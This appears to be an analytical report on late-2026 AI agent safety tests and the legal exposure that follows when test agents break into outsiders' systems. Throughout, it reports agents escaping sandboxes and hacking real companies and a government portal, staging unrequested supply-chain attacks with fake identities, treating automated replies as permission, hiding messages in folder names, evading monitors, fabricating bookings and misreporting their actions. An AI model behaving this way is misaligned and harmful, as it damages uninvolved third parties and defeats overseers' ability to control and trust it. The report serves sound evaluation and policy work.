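The July test relied on the models' good behaviour to prevent harm beyond AISI's own network. Later in October, AISI (2026) changed this policy, writing that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

AISI is also checking whether it missed earlier incidents. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts containing nearly four million messages. The transcripts average about 100 messages each, far fewer than in the July runs. Finding no incidents would therefore be less reassuring about long tests than about short ones, because long tests give an agent more time to run out of permitted options.

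Anthropic's analysis in October added details about the other eight Mythos 5 runs. In six of them, according to XenoSpectrum, the agent repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer used for the test. AISI had said in August that no agent tried to attack its systems. The two accounts are compatible if the computer was the agent's own virtual machine, but that needs to be confirmed.

Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. There is some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic found its own incidents only by searching old records, though its monitoring may have improved since then.

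So far, the detailed investigations have come from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and was still agreeing on the scope. METR runs its own tests on AISI's software, so it knows the tools well but is not a complete outsider. METR does not appear to have published the review yet.

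## What simulated tests say about an agent in use

A fully simulated test avoids the risk that AISI's open test imposed on strangers, but the tester then has to work out what the results mean for an agent with real customers. Two tests from 2026 show how hard that can be. One looked for leaks of confidential data during office work, and the other looked for attacks on software projects during a hacking exercise.

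### Office agents and confidential data

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran the office test together. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe twelve routine tasks in which nobody tries to trick the agent. Each institute designed six, and both ran all twelve.

In one task, an assistant schedules a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mention that the assistant's employer may sue the other company, a detail only colleagues should see. In another, an agent must copy settings from a private code repository to a public one without copying the passwords. In a customer service task, a pushy customer asks who supplies a late laptop and at what price.

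Most of the tools were local copies of real ones, filled with invented data and many irrelevant files. Slack, a workplace chat service, is hard to copy, so the Korean team connected its agents to a real workspace where actual users could see their posts. Some runs also created events in a real Google calendar, so the test was not completely closed, though the risk to outsiders was small.

The institutes kept the three models anonymous. A fourth model played the user and graded each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. The criteria were as factual as possible, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password that one program uses to access another). The grader read the whole record, including the tool calls, because an agent's final message may leave out what it sent to whom. If the agent never sent an email, criteria about the email's contents counted as not applicable.

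Each institute gave each model ten attempts at each task, for a total of 720 runs. Singapore left out 17 that reached its limit of 60 steps. Pooling the counts for the twelve tasks gives these results:

| Model | Version of the test | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| A | Korea | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| B | Singapore | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| B | Korea | 51% | 77% | 33% |
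| C | Singapore | 57% | 46% | 21% |
| C | Korea | 47% | 43% | 23% |

The agents were both fully correct and fully safe in 27% of all runs. They broke at least one safety criterion in 42% of the runs where any applied. Some criteria covered lesser faults, such as including an access token in an email to a colleague, so the 42% is not the rate at which the agents leaked secrets to outsiders.

About five safety criteria applied to each run, and the agents met about 88% of them. If failures were independent, about 54% of runs (0.884⁵) would have been fully safe. The actual figure was 58%. Most unsafe runs probably failed on one or two criteria. An agent can therefore meet most of the criteria and still make a mistake in about four in ten runs.

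Finishing the job and protecting the data were largely separate skills. In Singapore's version of the laptop task, models A and C met every correctness criterion in all ten runs but broke at least one safety criterion each time, so a test of customer service alone would have given them full marks.

Baek and colleagues stress how much the scores differed between the two institutes, even though both used the same tasks and models. The pooled figures suggest that the difference was mainly in correctness. The share of fully safe runs differed by at most about four percentage points for any model. This consistency is encouraging, but the two versions of the test shared a grader and most of their design, so they resemble each other far more than either resembles a real office.

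### Mistakes by the agent, the user and the grader

Some of the failures would have been easy to miss in use. In one refund task, the agent noted that it must not tell the customer about an internal risk flag. It then listed the flag in a message to the customer and recorded that it had kept the information private. In a flight-booking task, an agent claimed to see a confirmation page that its browser had never shown, and entered both flights in the real calendar.

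Agents also sent at least eight welcome emails to addresses they had made up, usually by shortening the company's name. The files for that task contained passwords and health information. With a real email account, a message to a wrong address could have reached a stranger.

The simulated users also made mistakes. One agent correctly said it could not verify a booking, and the model playing the user replied with an invented confirmation number and flight times. The agent then carried on using this false information. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started acting as the assistant and offered to help the agent. Giving the simulated user more background about the task reduced such problems.

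Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the automated grader on 3 of 408 criteria in Singapore's version and 18 of 408 in Korea's. Most disagreements were about how to interpret a criterion. For example, one agent had to summarise software issues without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The grader marked it safe, while the human reviewer said the test had not shown whether the agent would protect the secrets.

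The reviewer was right, since otherwise an agent could improve its safety score by doing less work. Korea marked 19% of the safety criteria in its own tasks as not applicable for model C, because that agent often stopped before it reached the risky step. Reports should give the share of criteria marked not applicable alongside the safety score. Excluding the 17 runs creates a similar problem, because an agent could have leaked something before it ran out of steps.

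### Astra's attacks on a simulated internet

After agents attacked real outsiders during hacking exercises in July, AISI ran a simulated test to see whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, would do the same. It published the test on 28 September 2026. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software that the target installs. An agent in AISI's July test had tried this on a stranger's project.

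According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a tool called Petri used language models to simulate everything around the agent. When Astra tried to run a command or post a comment, a model made up the result. This is safer for outsiders than a sandbox, because the agent's commands never run on a real machine. But a model can invent results that no real machine or person would give.

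AISI switched off the safety classifiers for hacking and asked the agent only to complete an evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had requested. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none, but it was given a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

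Astra invented identities to deceive simulated developers and hid malicious code in simulated open-source projects. It also used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, much as the agent in July had argued with the student who found its malware.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Financial Express says the attacks became much rarer, but Astra still completed some. Its reasoning often acknowledged the limits, but it went ahead anyway. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives two of Astra's reasons, that an action was harmless and that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

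Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. This result is harder to apply to an agent in use, because a person might have said no and Astra might have obeyed. But many companies will run agents overnight or in large numbers, with nobody available to answer. The test suggests that the harness should stop an agent when its request for permission goes unanswered.

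### Two tests that disagree about the same models

OpenAI had tested a similar tendency and got the opposite result. When it launched Astra on 3 September, it described a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In AISI's test, Astra was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than four.

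The tests counted different things. OpenAI counted any case in which a model went beyond its permitted targets, while AISI's headline figure covers completed attacks of one kind. The scenarios also differed, and the versions of Astra may have differed too, because AISI tested it before release.

Training is another possible explanation. If OpenAI trained Astra on situations like the Hugging Face break-in, the model might behave well in those but badly in others. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document about the model's safety, originally left this unclear. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised it to explain which tests it had built after training. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

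That warning applies to the 0%. AISI's result shows that Astra had not generally learned to stay in scope, but it does not show that OpenAI measured wrongly or prove that Astra is more dangerous than Sol in every use. Even how a test ranks two models can depend on the scenario, so a buyer should look for a test that resembles the intended work.

### From a test rate to a rate in use

Suppose an agent meets several kinds of situation in use. If *w*ᵢ is the share of its tasks that involve situation *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the chance of a failure there, the overall failure rate is:

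*r* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

A simulated test estimates some of the *p*ᵢ but usually gives no information about the *w*ᵢ, because the tester chooses situations for their risk rather than for how often they occur.

In the laptop task, Models A and C broke a safety criterion in every one of Singapore's runs. If 2% of a shop's customers press for supplier details, and the agent fails with all of them, it will fail this way in 2% of conversations. That is far below the 100% in the tests, but it is still 200 failures in 10,000 conversations. The rate will rise if customers learn that pressing works.

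Tests without safeguards can also make *p*ᵢ too high. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran without the safeguards OpenAI used in its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to under 1% of the baseline.

OpenAI measured a reduction to 1% of a baseline, which is different from a failure rate of 1%. If the same reduction applied to AISI's 29.2%, Astra would complete an attack in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 such runs. But OpenAI used different tasks, so the reduction may not carry over. Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's models may also lose part of the protection, because they write their own instructions and harness. A provider could make the comparison more useful by running the same scenarios with no safeguards, with each safeguard separately and with all of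 them together.

The distinction between ability and tendency also matters here. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports on tests in which agents were asked to break into a simulated company network. AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Help Net Security says both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The newer Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

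These figures measure what the models can do when told to attack, not how often an agent would attack unasked, which the September test tried to measure. AISI says a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, so the figures may understate what a determined attacker could do after getting round the safeguards.

### When an agent suspects a test

AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its September results, meaning that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated. People usually worry that an agent will behave better when it suspects a test, which would make the simulation understate the risk.

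Suspecting a simulation can also make an agent more careless. In the Singapore–Korea test, agents rarely mentioned a simulation, and only in the flight-booking task. After a website rejected a card, one agent decided that this was a demonstration site and looked for a test payment button. Another could not open the booking site, so it invented reservation details and prepared to add them to the user's calendar. An agent that did the same when a real website failed could leave its user without a ticket.

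Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share *a* of runs. If it fails at rate *s* in those and at rate *u* in the others, the tester sees:

observed rate = *as* + (1 − *a*)*u*

If the observed rate is 29.2% and *a* is one half, *u* could be anywhere from 0% to about 58%. The tester therefore has to compare behaviour in the suspicious runs with behaviour in the rest, as well as counting the suspicious runs. That comparison can mislead if the suspicious runs were also harder.

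How often an agent misbehaves when it suspects a simulation still matters after release, because an agent in use could mistake real targets for simulated ones, as Anthropic's agents did. Eastern Eye reports AISI's view that Astra's actions were failures to follow the evaluation's instructions, even if awareness of the simulation influenced some of them. This seems right, because the instructions made no exception for simulated victims.

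Testers mostly detect an agent's suspicion that it is being tested by reading what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI looks for "verbalised metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It separately tracks cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Neither measure detects suspicion that the model does not write down.

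Financial Express describes an OpenAI experiment on whether models could alter their written reasoning when told to. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. So when Astra doesn't mention being tested, that is weaker evidence that it was unaware of the test than it would be for an older model.

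Testers can try to remove the clues. The Singapore–Korea team used the same interfaces as real tools, disguised local web addresses and file paths, and set believable dates. But an agent with a working computer can still find out a great deal about its surroundings. In April, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

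### What the simulation leaves out

A simulation contains only what somebody thought to include. Before May 2026, a simulation of OpenAI's research network would probably have had a package service that only supplied packages. The real service also let agents leave messages for each other. After OpenAI restricted it in July, agents that had been trained while the service still allowed messages found that they could write them in folder names instead. A simulation with one agent and a flawless package service could not have shown any of this.

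Recreating known incidents is a good way to find out whether a new model repeats them, and AISI says its results support this method. It says testers must also find failures that earlier models did not have, and that how to do so remains an urgent open question.

Providers can also draw test tasks from actual use. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks give better estimates of how often each situation arises, at least among OpenAI's programmers, but may be less informative about an agent that answers customers or books travel. Astra could also cause more incidents than Sol, even at half the rate, if people give it more work or wider access.

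There is already evidence that agents exceed their limits on real systems. In September, according to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. One case cannot confirm a simulated rate, because nobody knows how many similar runs ended without trouble. But it does mean that providers should not dismiss such behaviour as an effect of simulation.

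### Releasing an agent in stages

Staged release means giving an agent to a small group first, watching what it does, and widening access only if the results are good enough. Unlike a simulation, it shows which situations occur in use and how real people respond. It also limits how many people a failure can affect.

Suppose an agent causes serious harm in 1 of every 5,000 runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)ⁿ:

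| Stage | Runs | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated test | 500 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Limited release | 10,000 | 86% | 2 |
| General release | 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 200 |

The simulated test would probably miss the problem. A limited release would probably reveal it after about two failures, and if the provider stopped there, it would avoid most of the 200 failures that a general release would cause. But those two failures would affect real people, so a limited release can't replace a simulated test, which can find the more common failures without harming anyone.

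The calculation also holds only if the provider notices failures. Anthropic found its agents' intrusions months after the first one, so a limited release lasting a few days would not have revealed them. A stage should last long enough for somebody to detect and investigate a failure, and for people outside the company to report one.

OpenAI introduced Astra in stages, starting with its own staff. According to the OpenAI system card, the model had to pass tests of its behaviour before internal use. Its use was then restricted for a period before more employees could use it as a coding agent. Software monitored every use of Astra with tools and alerted people who could stop it. OpenAI also paused work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements until it met them.

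The public stages were much shorter. On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited number of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it over the following days. A few days is enough to find a common fault, but probably not a rare one that takes weeks to investigate. OpenAI partly made up for this by extending its monitoring to all outside uses of Astra with tools.

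Such monitoring has limits. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI has mostly seen this when it asked the model to evade them. It also says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A stage is useful only if the provider is prepared to stop. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Eastern Eye quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation. It also fell short on telling users accurately what it had done, a failure also seen in other agents in the Singapore–Korea test. OpenAI found these problems in internal tests, before any customer had the model.

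The provider should decide in advance what would halt a release, since it will be under pressure to explain away a bad result once customers are waiting. For a purchasing agent, the provider might stop widening access after one unauthorised payment, and withdraw the agent from everyone after one attempt to enter another company's systems. The first customers can agree to the remaining risk and accept lower spending limits or closer monitoring. The suppliers the agent emails have not agreed to anything, so the first stage should also limit whom the agent can contact.

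## US computer-crime law when a test reaches other people's systems

When an agent under test gets into someone else's computer, the main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal statute from the 1980s that punishes hacking and lets some victims sue. Congress wrote it with human intruders in mind. In August, three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr noted in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. This matters because nearly every offence in the Act depends on what somebody knew or intended.

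### What the Act prohibits

The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* lists seven offences. The broadest is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication, in practice almost every machine on the internet, including some outside the United States. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000. A prosecutor could argue that a company testing its products acts for commercial advantage.

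The Act deals with damage separately, in three offences with different mental states:

| Provision | What the person does | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends a program, code or command | Intends it | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Is reckless about it | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | None required, but there must also be a loss | 1 year |

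The ten-year and five-year maximums apply only if the offence caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 or damage to ten or more computers.

"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Deleting an account is damage, but copying a database probably isn't, because the original stays intact. "Loss" is broader and includes any reasonable cost to a victim, such as paying someone to investigate a break-in and restore the system.

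Anyone who suffers damage or loss because of a violation of the Act can sue the violator for compensation or an injunction. The conduct must involve one of five listed harms, and for most companies the relevant one is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The victim must sue within two years of the conduct or of discovering the damage. Victims cannot sue under the Act for negligent software design, so one who argues only that the provider built a bad model will lose. Because the suit must be against a "violator", the victim has to prove every element of an offence, including intent, though to a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

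### A broken sandbox and an open connection

OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through flaws in a package service. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its contractor Irregular knew was open. Most elements of the Act apply to both cases in much the same way.

None of the victims had authorised the access, even where the agents used working passwords. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from a US law firm, describes Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over an AI browser that shopped in customers' accounts, using passwords the customers had supplied and with their consent. The court still found that Amazon would probably succeed on some of its claims, largely because the browser continued to access the accounts after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. The court's injunction was on hold during an appeal when the advisory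 came out in July. If a customer's consent may not be enough to authorise access, a password that a customer exposed by accident is a much weaker basis for claiming authorisation.

The agents obtained information in both cases, and there is evidence that they also caused damage. An OpenAI agent edited one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and an Anthropic agent deleted an account at the company that shared a name with its fictional target. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and hire specialists, so its losses must be far above the $5,000 threshold. A small business could also reach that threshold fairly quickly, since a consultant who charged $250 an hour would bill $5,000 in 20 hours.

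The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published is harder to classify. Lowenstein Sandler points out that 15 systems fetched and ran the package themselves, so the agent neither reached them nor knew of them. The offence of sending code fits this better than the offence of accessing a computer, but it requires intent to cause damage. The agent's later use of one company's stolen credentials was a more ordinary case of access.

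The loss threshold could also be a problem here, because only the government may add together losses from a related course of conduct that affected other computers. If each of the 15 companies spent $1,000 checking its systems, a prosecutor could count $15,000, but a company that sued alone might fall short of the threshold.

The two cases differ on intent. An AI agent is probably not a "person" under the Act, so a court would have to find that the company itself had the intent. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to hack only the test's own targets, and the instructions limited each agent to one vulnerability. But staff knew by 27 June that agents were using the package service to reach other systems, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July with that service still connected to the internet.

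A prosecutor might describe this as wilful blindness, a doctrine under which someone who deliberately avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird expect the doctrine to matter for companies that avoid asking how their agents get results. It doesn't fit OpenAI very well, because OpenAI's staff investigated and repaired the flaws they found. The doctrine is also a way to prove knowledge, whereas the offences most relevant here require intentional access.

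Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its staff thought there was no connection, so they can't have intended the agents to use it.

These conclusions could reverse if a court treated an agent's apparent intentions as the company's own, as courts can with an employee's. The agents that attacked the namesake company had worked out that it was real, so Anthropic's ignorance of the open connection would help its defense much less. At least one OpenAI agent had written that its permission did not extend to Hugging Face. Criminal courts would have good reason to hesitate before attributing an agent's intentions to a company, since even Anthropic now says it relied too much on its models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed.

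### Whether switching off safeguards is reckless

OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers for the test. Cohen and colleagues argue that disabling safeguards on a highly capable model, in an environment connected to outside networks, supports a plausible theory of recklessness under section 1030(a)(5)(B). OpenAI does look careless, because its agents were unusually persistent, their task was hacking, and the only way out of the sandbox was a service they had already misused.

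But the recklessness in (a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Someone who deliberately enters a hospital's network to look around, then crashes a server by running commands they don't understand, commits this offence. A tester who carelessly leaves a gap in a sandbox is reckless about whether any access will happen, and none of the Act's seven offences covers that. Subsection (a)(5)(A) does not mention access, but it doesn't help a prosecutor here because it requires the damage to be intentional.

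A better version of the argument would be that the tester knew an intrusion was practically certain, which criminal law sometimes treats as equivalent to intending it. This is easier to argue about a large testing programme than about one run. If a company knew that 1 run in 10,000 would reach an outsider, and launched 30,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one intrusion would be:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

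OpenAI does not appear to have had such an estimate before July. Testers now have at least Anthropic's published count of intrusions, so a company that repeated the test with the same open connection would find it harder to claim surprise.

Alston & Bird give disabled safeguards less weight. They think intent would be difficult to prove if neither the developer nor the operator anticipated what the agent did. Disabled controls, ignored warnings and excessive permissions could make it easier to prove, but as evidence of what the company knew. On this view, the alert on 27 June is worse for OpenAI than the missing classifiers. Anthropic and AISI had also switched off classifiers, but continuing after staff had confirmed that agents were attacking the surrounding systems is much harder to explain as ordinary practice.

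### Morris and Bowen

Cohen and colleagues rely on two earlier cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers. Morris had not meant to cause damage, but the court held that, under the version of the Act then in force, the government only had to prove he intended the unauthorised access.

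*Morris* helps a prosecutor in one respect, because Morris was convicted even though he did not choose each machine or direct the program after releasing it. But he wrote the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic set their agents to work on simulated targets.

In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner sued over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to the car's system. A federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent, but it ruled only on the allegations and did not find that Porsche had broken the law. Porsche had also meant to send the update to its customers' cars.

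In both cases, the defendant intended the access but not the damage. In the July tests, the companies intended neither. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law could apply to these incidents whether people blame "rogue AI" or "human hubris". That seems too strong for the "rogue AI" description, because the more an agent departed from its instructions, the less its operator resembles Morris. A tester who told an agent to break into any computer it could find on the live internet would be a closer parallel to Morris.

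### Claims that do not depend on intent

Negligence fits both sets of facts better. The victim has to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Anthropic and Irregular had not checked the connection, and OpenAI had let its run continue in June. The CFAA bars suits over negligent software design only when they are brought under the CFAA itself, so it does not prevent a claim under state law.

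Such a claim is still difficult because many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and much of what Hugging Face lost was staff time and money. A provider could also point out that other testers had disabled the same safeguards, although a common practice can still be careless. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) suggests that existing law may not give a clear answer.

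Negligence could also cover harm that involves no hacking. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), Anthropic revealed that one of its models sent a false homicide report to Philadelphia police in July. The CFAA may not apply to such an incident, because anyone can send the police a message.

A claim for breach of contract requires an agreement with the victim. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's terms of service may have applied to it. GitHub could argue that AISI accepted its terms when an agent opened an account there, though a court would have to decide whether the agent's click bound AISI. An agent that uses a stranger's stolen account doesn't obviously create an agreement with anyone. The contract between Anthropic and Irregular can settle which of them pays, but it can't reduce what either owes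 to a company that isn't party to the contract.

California's own hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code, covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. "Causes to be accessed" is a more natural fit than the CFAA's wording for a company whose agent breaks in, though the plaintiff still has to prove that the company acted knowingly.

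Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the lamp shop from the earlier examples sued a firm whose purchasing agent got into the shop's customer records, the firm couldn't argue that the agent made its own decision. The shop would still have to prove the rest of its claim, such as carelessness by the firm. AB 316 doesn't create a new claim and, as Alston & Bird note, it doesn't change federal criminal law.

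Prosecutors face a similar problem under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. For the basic offence, a person must intend to access a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. Carelessly leaving an agent connected to the internet would probably not be enough for either offence.

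### Executive Order 14409 and the record of a decision

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, before the July incidents. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally, and it specifically mentions AI agents.

Cohen and colleagues say that companies testing agents with fewer safeguards may now face legal risks that did not exist a few months earlier. Alston & Bird are more cautious, noting that the order neither creates new claims nor widens the Act. Investigations may have become more likely, but prosecutors still need the same proof of intent. The Justice Department also has a policy against charging good-faith security researchers, but the policy does not stop victims from suing.

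Both firms advise companies to keep records. Cohen and colleagues recommend documenting each decision to reduce a safeguard before making it, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved them. Alston & Bird also recommends keeping records of prompts, permissions, tool use and security alerts. The firm advises rehearsing the response to an agent that gets into a third party's systems, with legal, security and engineering staff.

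These records can help either side. Suppose a memo states that the classifiers will be off, that an engineer has confirmed there is no route to the internet, and that any outside connection will end the run. If the agent escapes through an unknown flaw, the memo is good evidence of care. But if the memo also lists the package service as a possible way out, and the manager approves the test without closing it, the memo proves that the company knew about the risk and went ahead, which is close to the usual legal meaning of recklessness.

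Writing less in response would be a mistake, because the logs would still show what the agent did, and a company that avoids asking about risks may invite an accusation of wilful blindness. A sensible company would record what it did about each risk and approve the test only after that work was done. The record also needs a review date, because an old approval, like AISI's for open internet access, is weak evidence that a later test was reasonable.

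### The Medicare portal and late notification

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that someone had asked to research medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used the portal normally, then got around its blocks after the site refused it some information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

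Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes an internal agent, not one working for a customer, that lacked the safeguards usual in public models. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, so it happened during testing or training, but it is unclear which. The CFAA does not distinguish between the two. It could also cover a computer in Australia whose use affected US commerce or communication.

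The break-in took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. That delay was mainly a failure to notice what the agent had done. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, even though it already knew about the break-in.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for security tips from the public. The email described the flaw and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the national cyber security coordinator and the office of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", but his own government had also been slow. A tester should contact a named person and confirm that they received the message.

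The CFAA does not require an intruder to notify its victim. US data-breach laws generally place the duty to notify customers on the organisation that held the data, which can't do so until it discovers the break-in. If only the tester has clear evidence of the break-in, the customers may not be told.

Late notification can still affect a claim. The victim may lose logs it would otherwise have kept, and may spend more on repairs because the flaw stayed open. A court could count some of those costs against a tester that had found the intrusion and waited. The delay also helps to establish what the tester knew. OpenAI knew by 12 August that an agent doing ordinary research could break into a government website, so it would struggle to call a similar later incident unforeseeable.

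On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to put transparency first even when it was unsure how important a case was. A US federal task force has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. That should get information to the government sooner, but the companies also need to tell the victims. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

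### Lawsuits and inquiries up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no federal criminal charges over these tests and no public settlement. In November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent intrusions into banks by AI agents. She did not name the banks or the other companies, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

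Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, but the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's hacking law and Unfair Competition Law. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

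LASST relies on AB 316 to block the argument that the agents acted on their own. To establish knowledge, it alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The June alert gives this some support. LASST's right to sue looks less secure because it does not claim that an agent hacked it. It relies instead on the staff time and resources it spent dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

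California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have that problem because he sues for the state. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI in the autumn, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) quoted him as saying that developers' responsibility to prevent cyberattacks extends to testing. He sued on 16 November.

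His suit makes two claims, neither of which requires proof that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. One, under the Unfair Competition Law, covers the unauthorised access and allegedly misleading statements about safety. The other treats OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance. The state argues that the potential harm to the public outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This argument could force a court to weigh the benefits of a dangerous test against the risks to strangers, which testers have so far done themselves.

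According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Not all of these were successful attacks. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before a person stopped it. If true, this would help the state's case, because OpenAI had already identified slow responses as a problem in August.

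The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named OpenAI organisations would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count the violations differently, but the more serious threats are an injunction that changes how OpenAI tests and an order to give up profits. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

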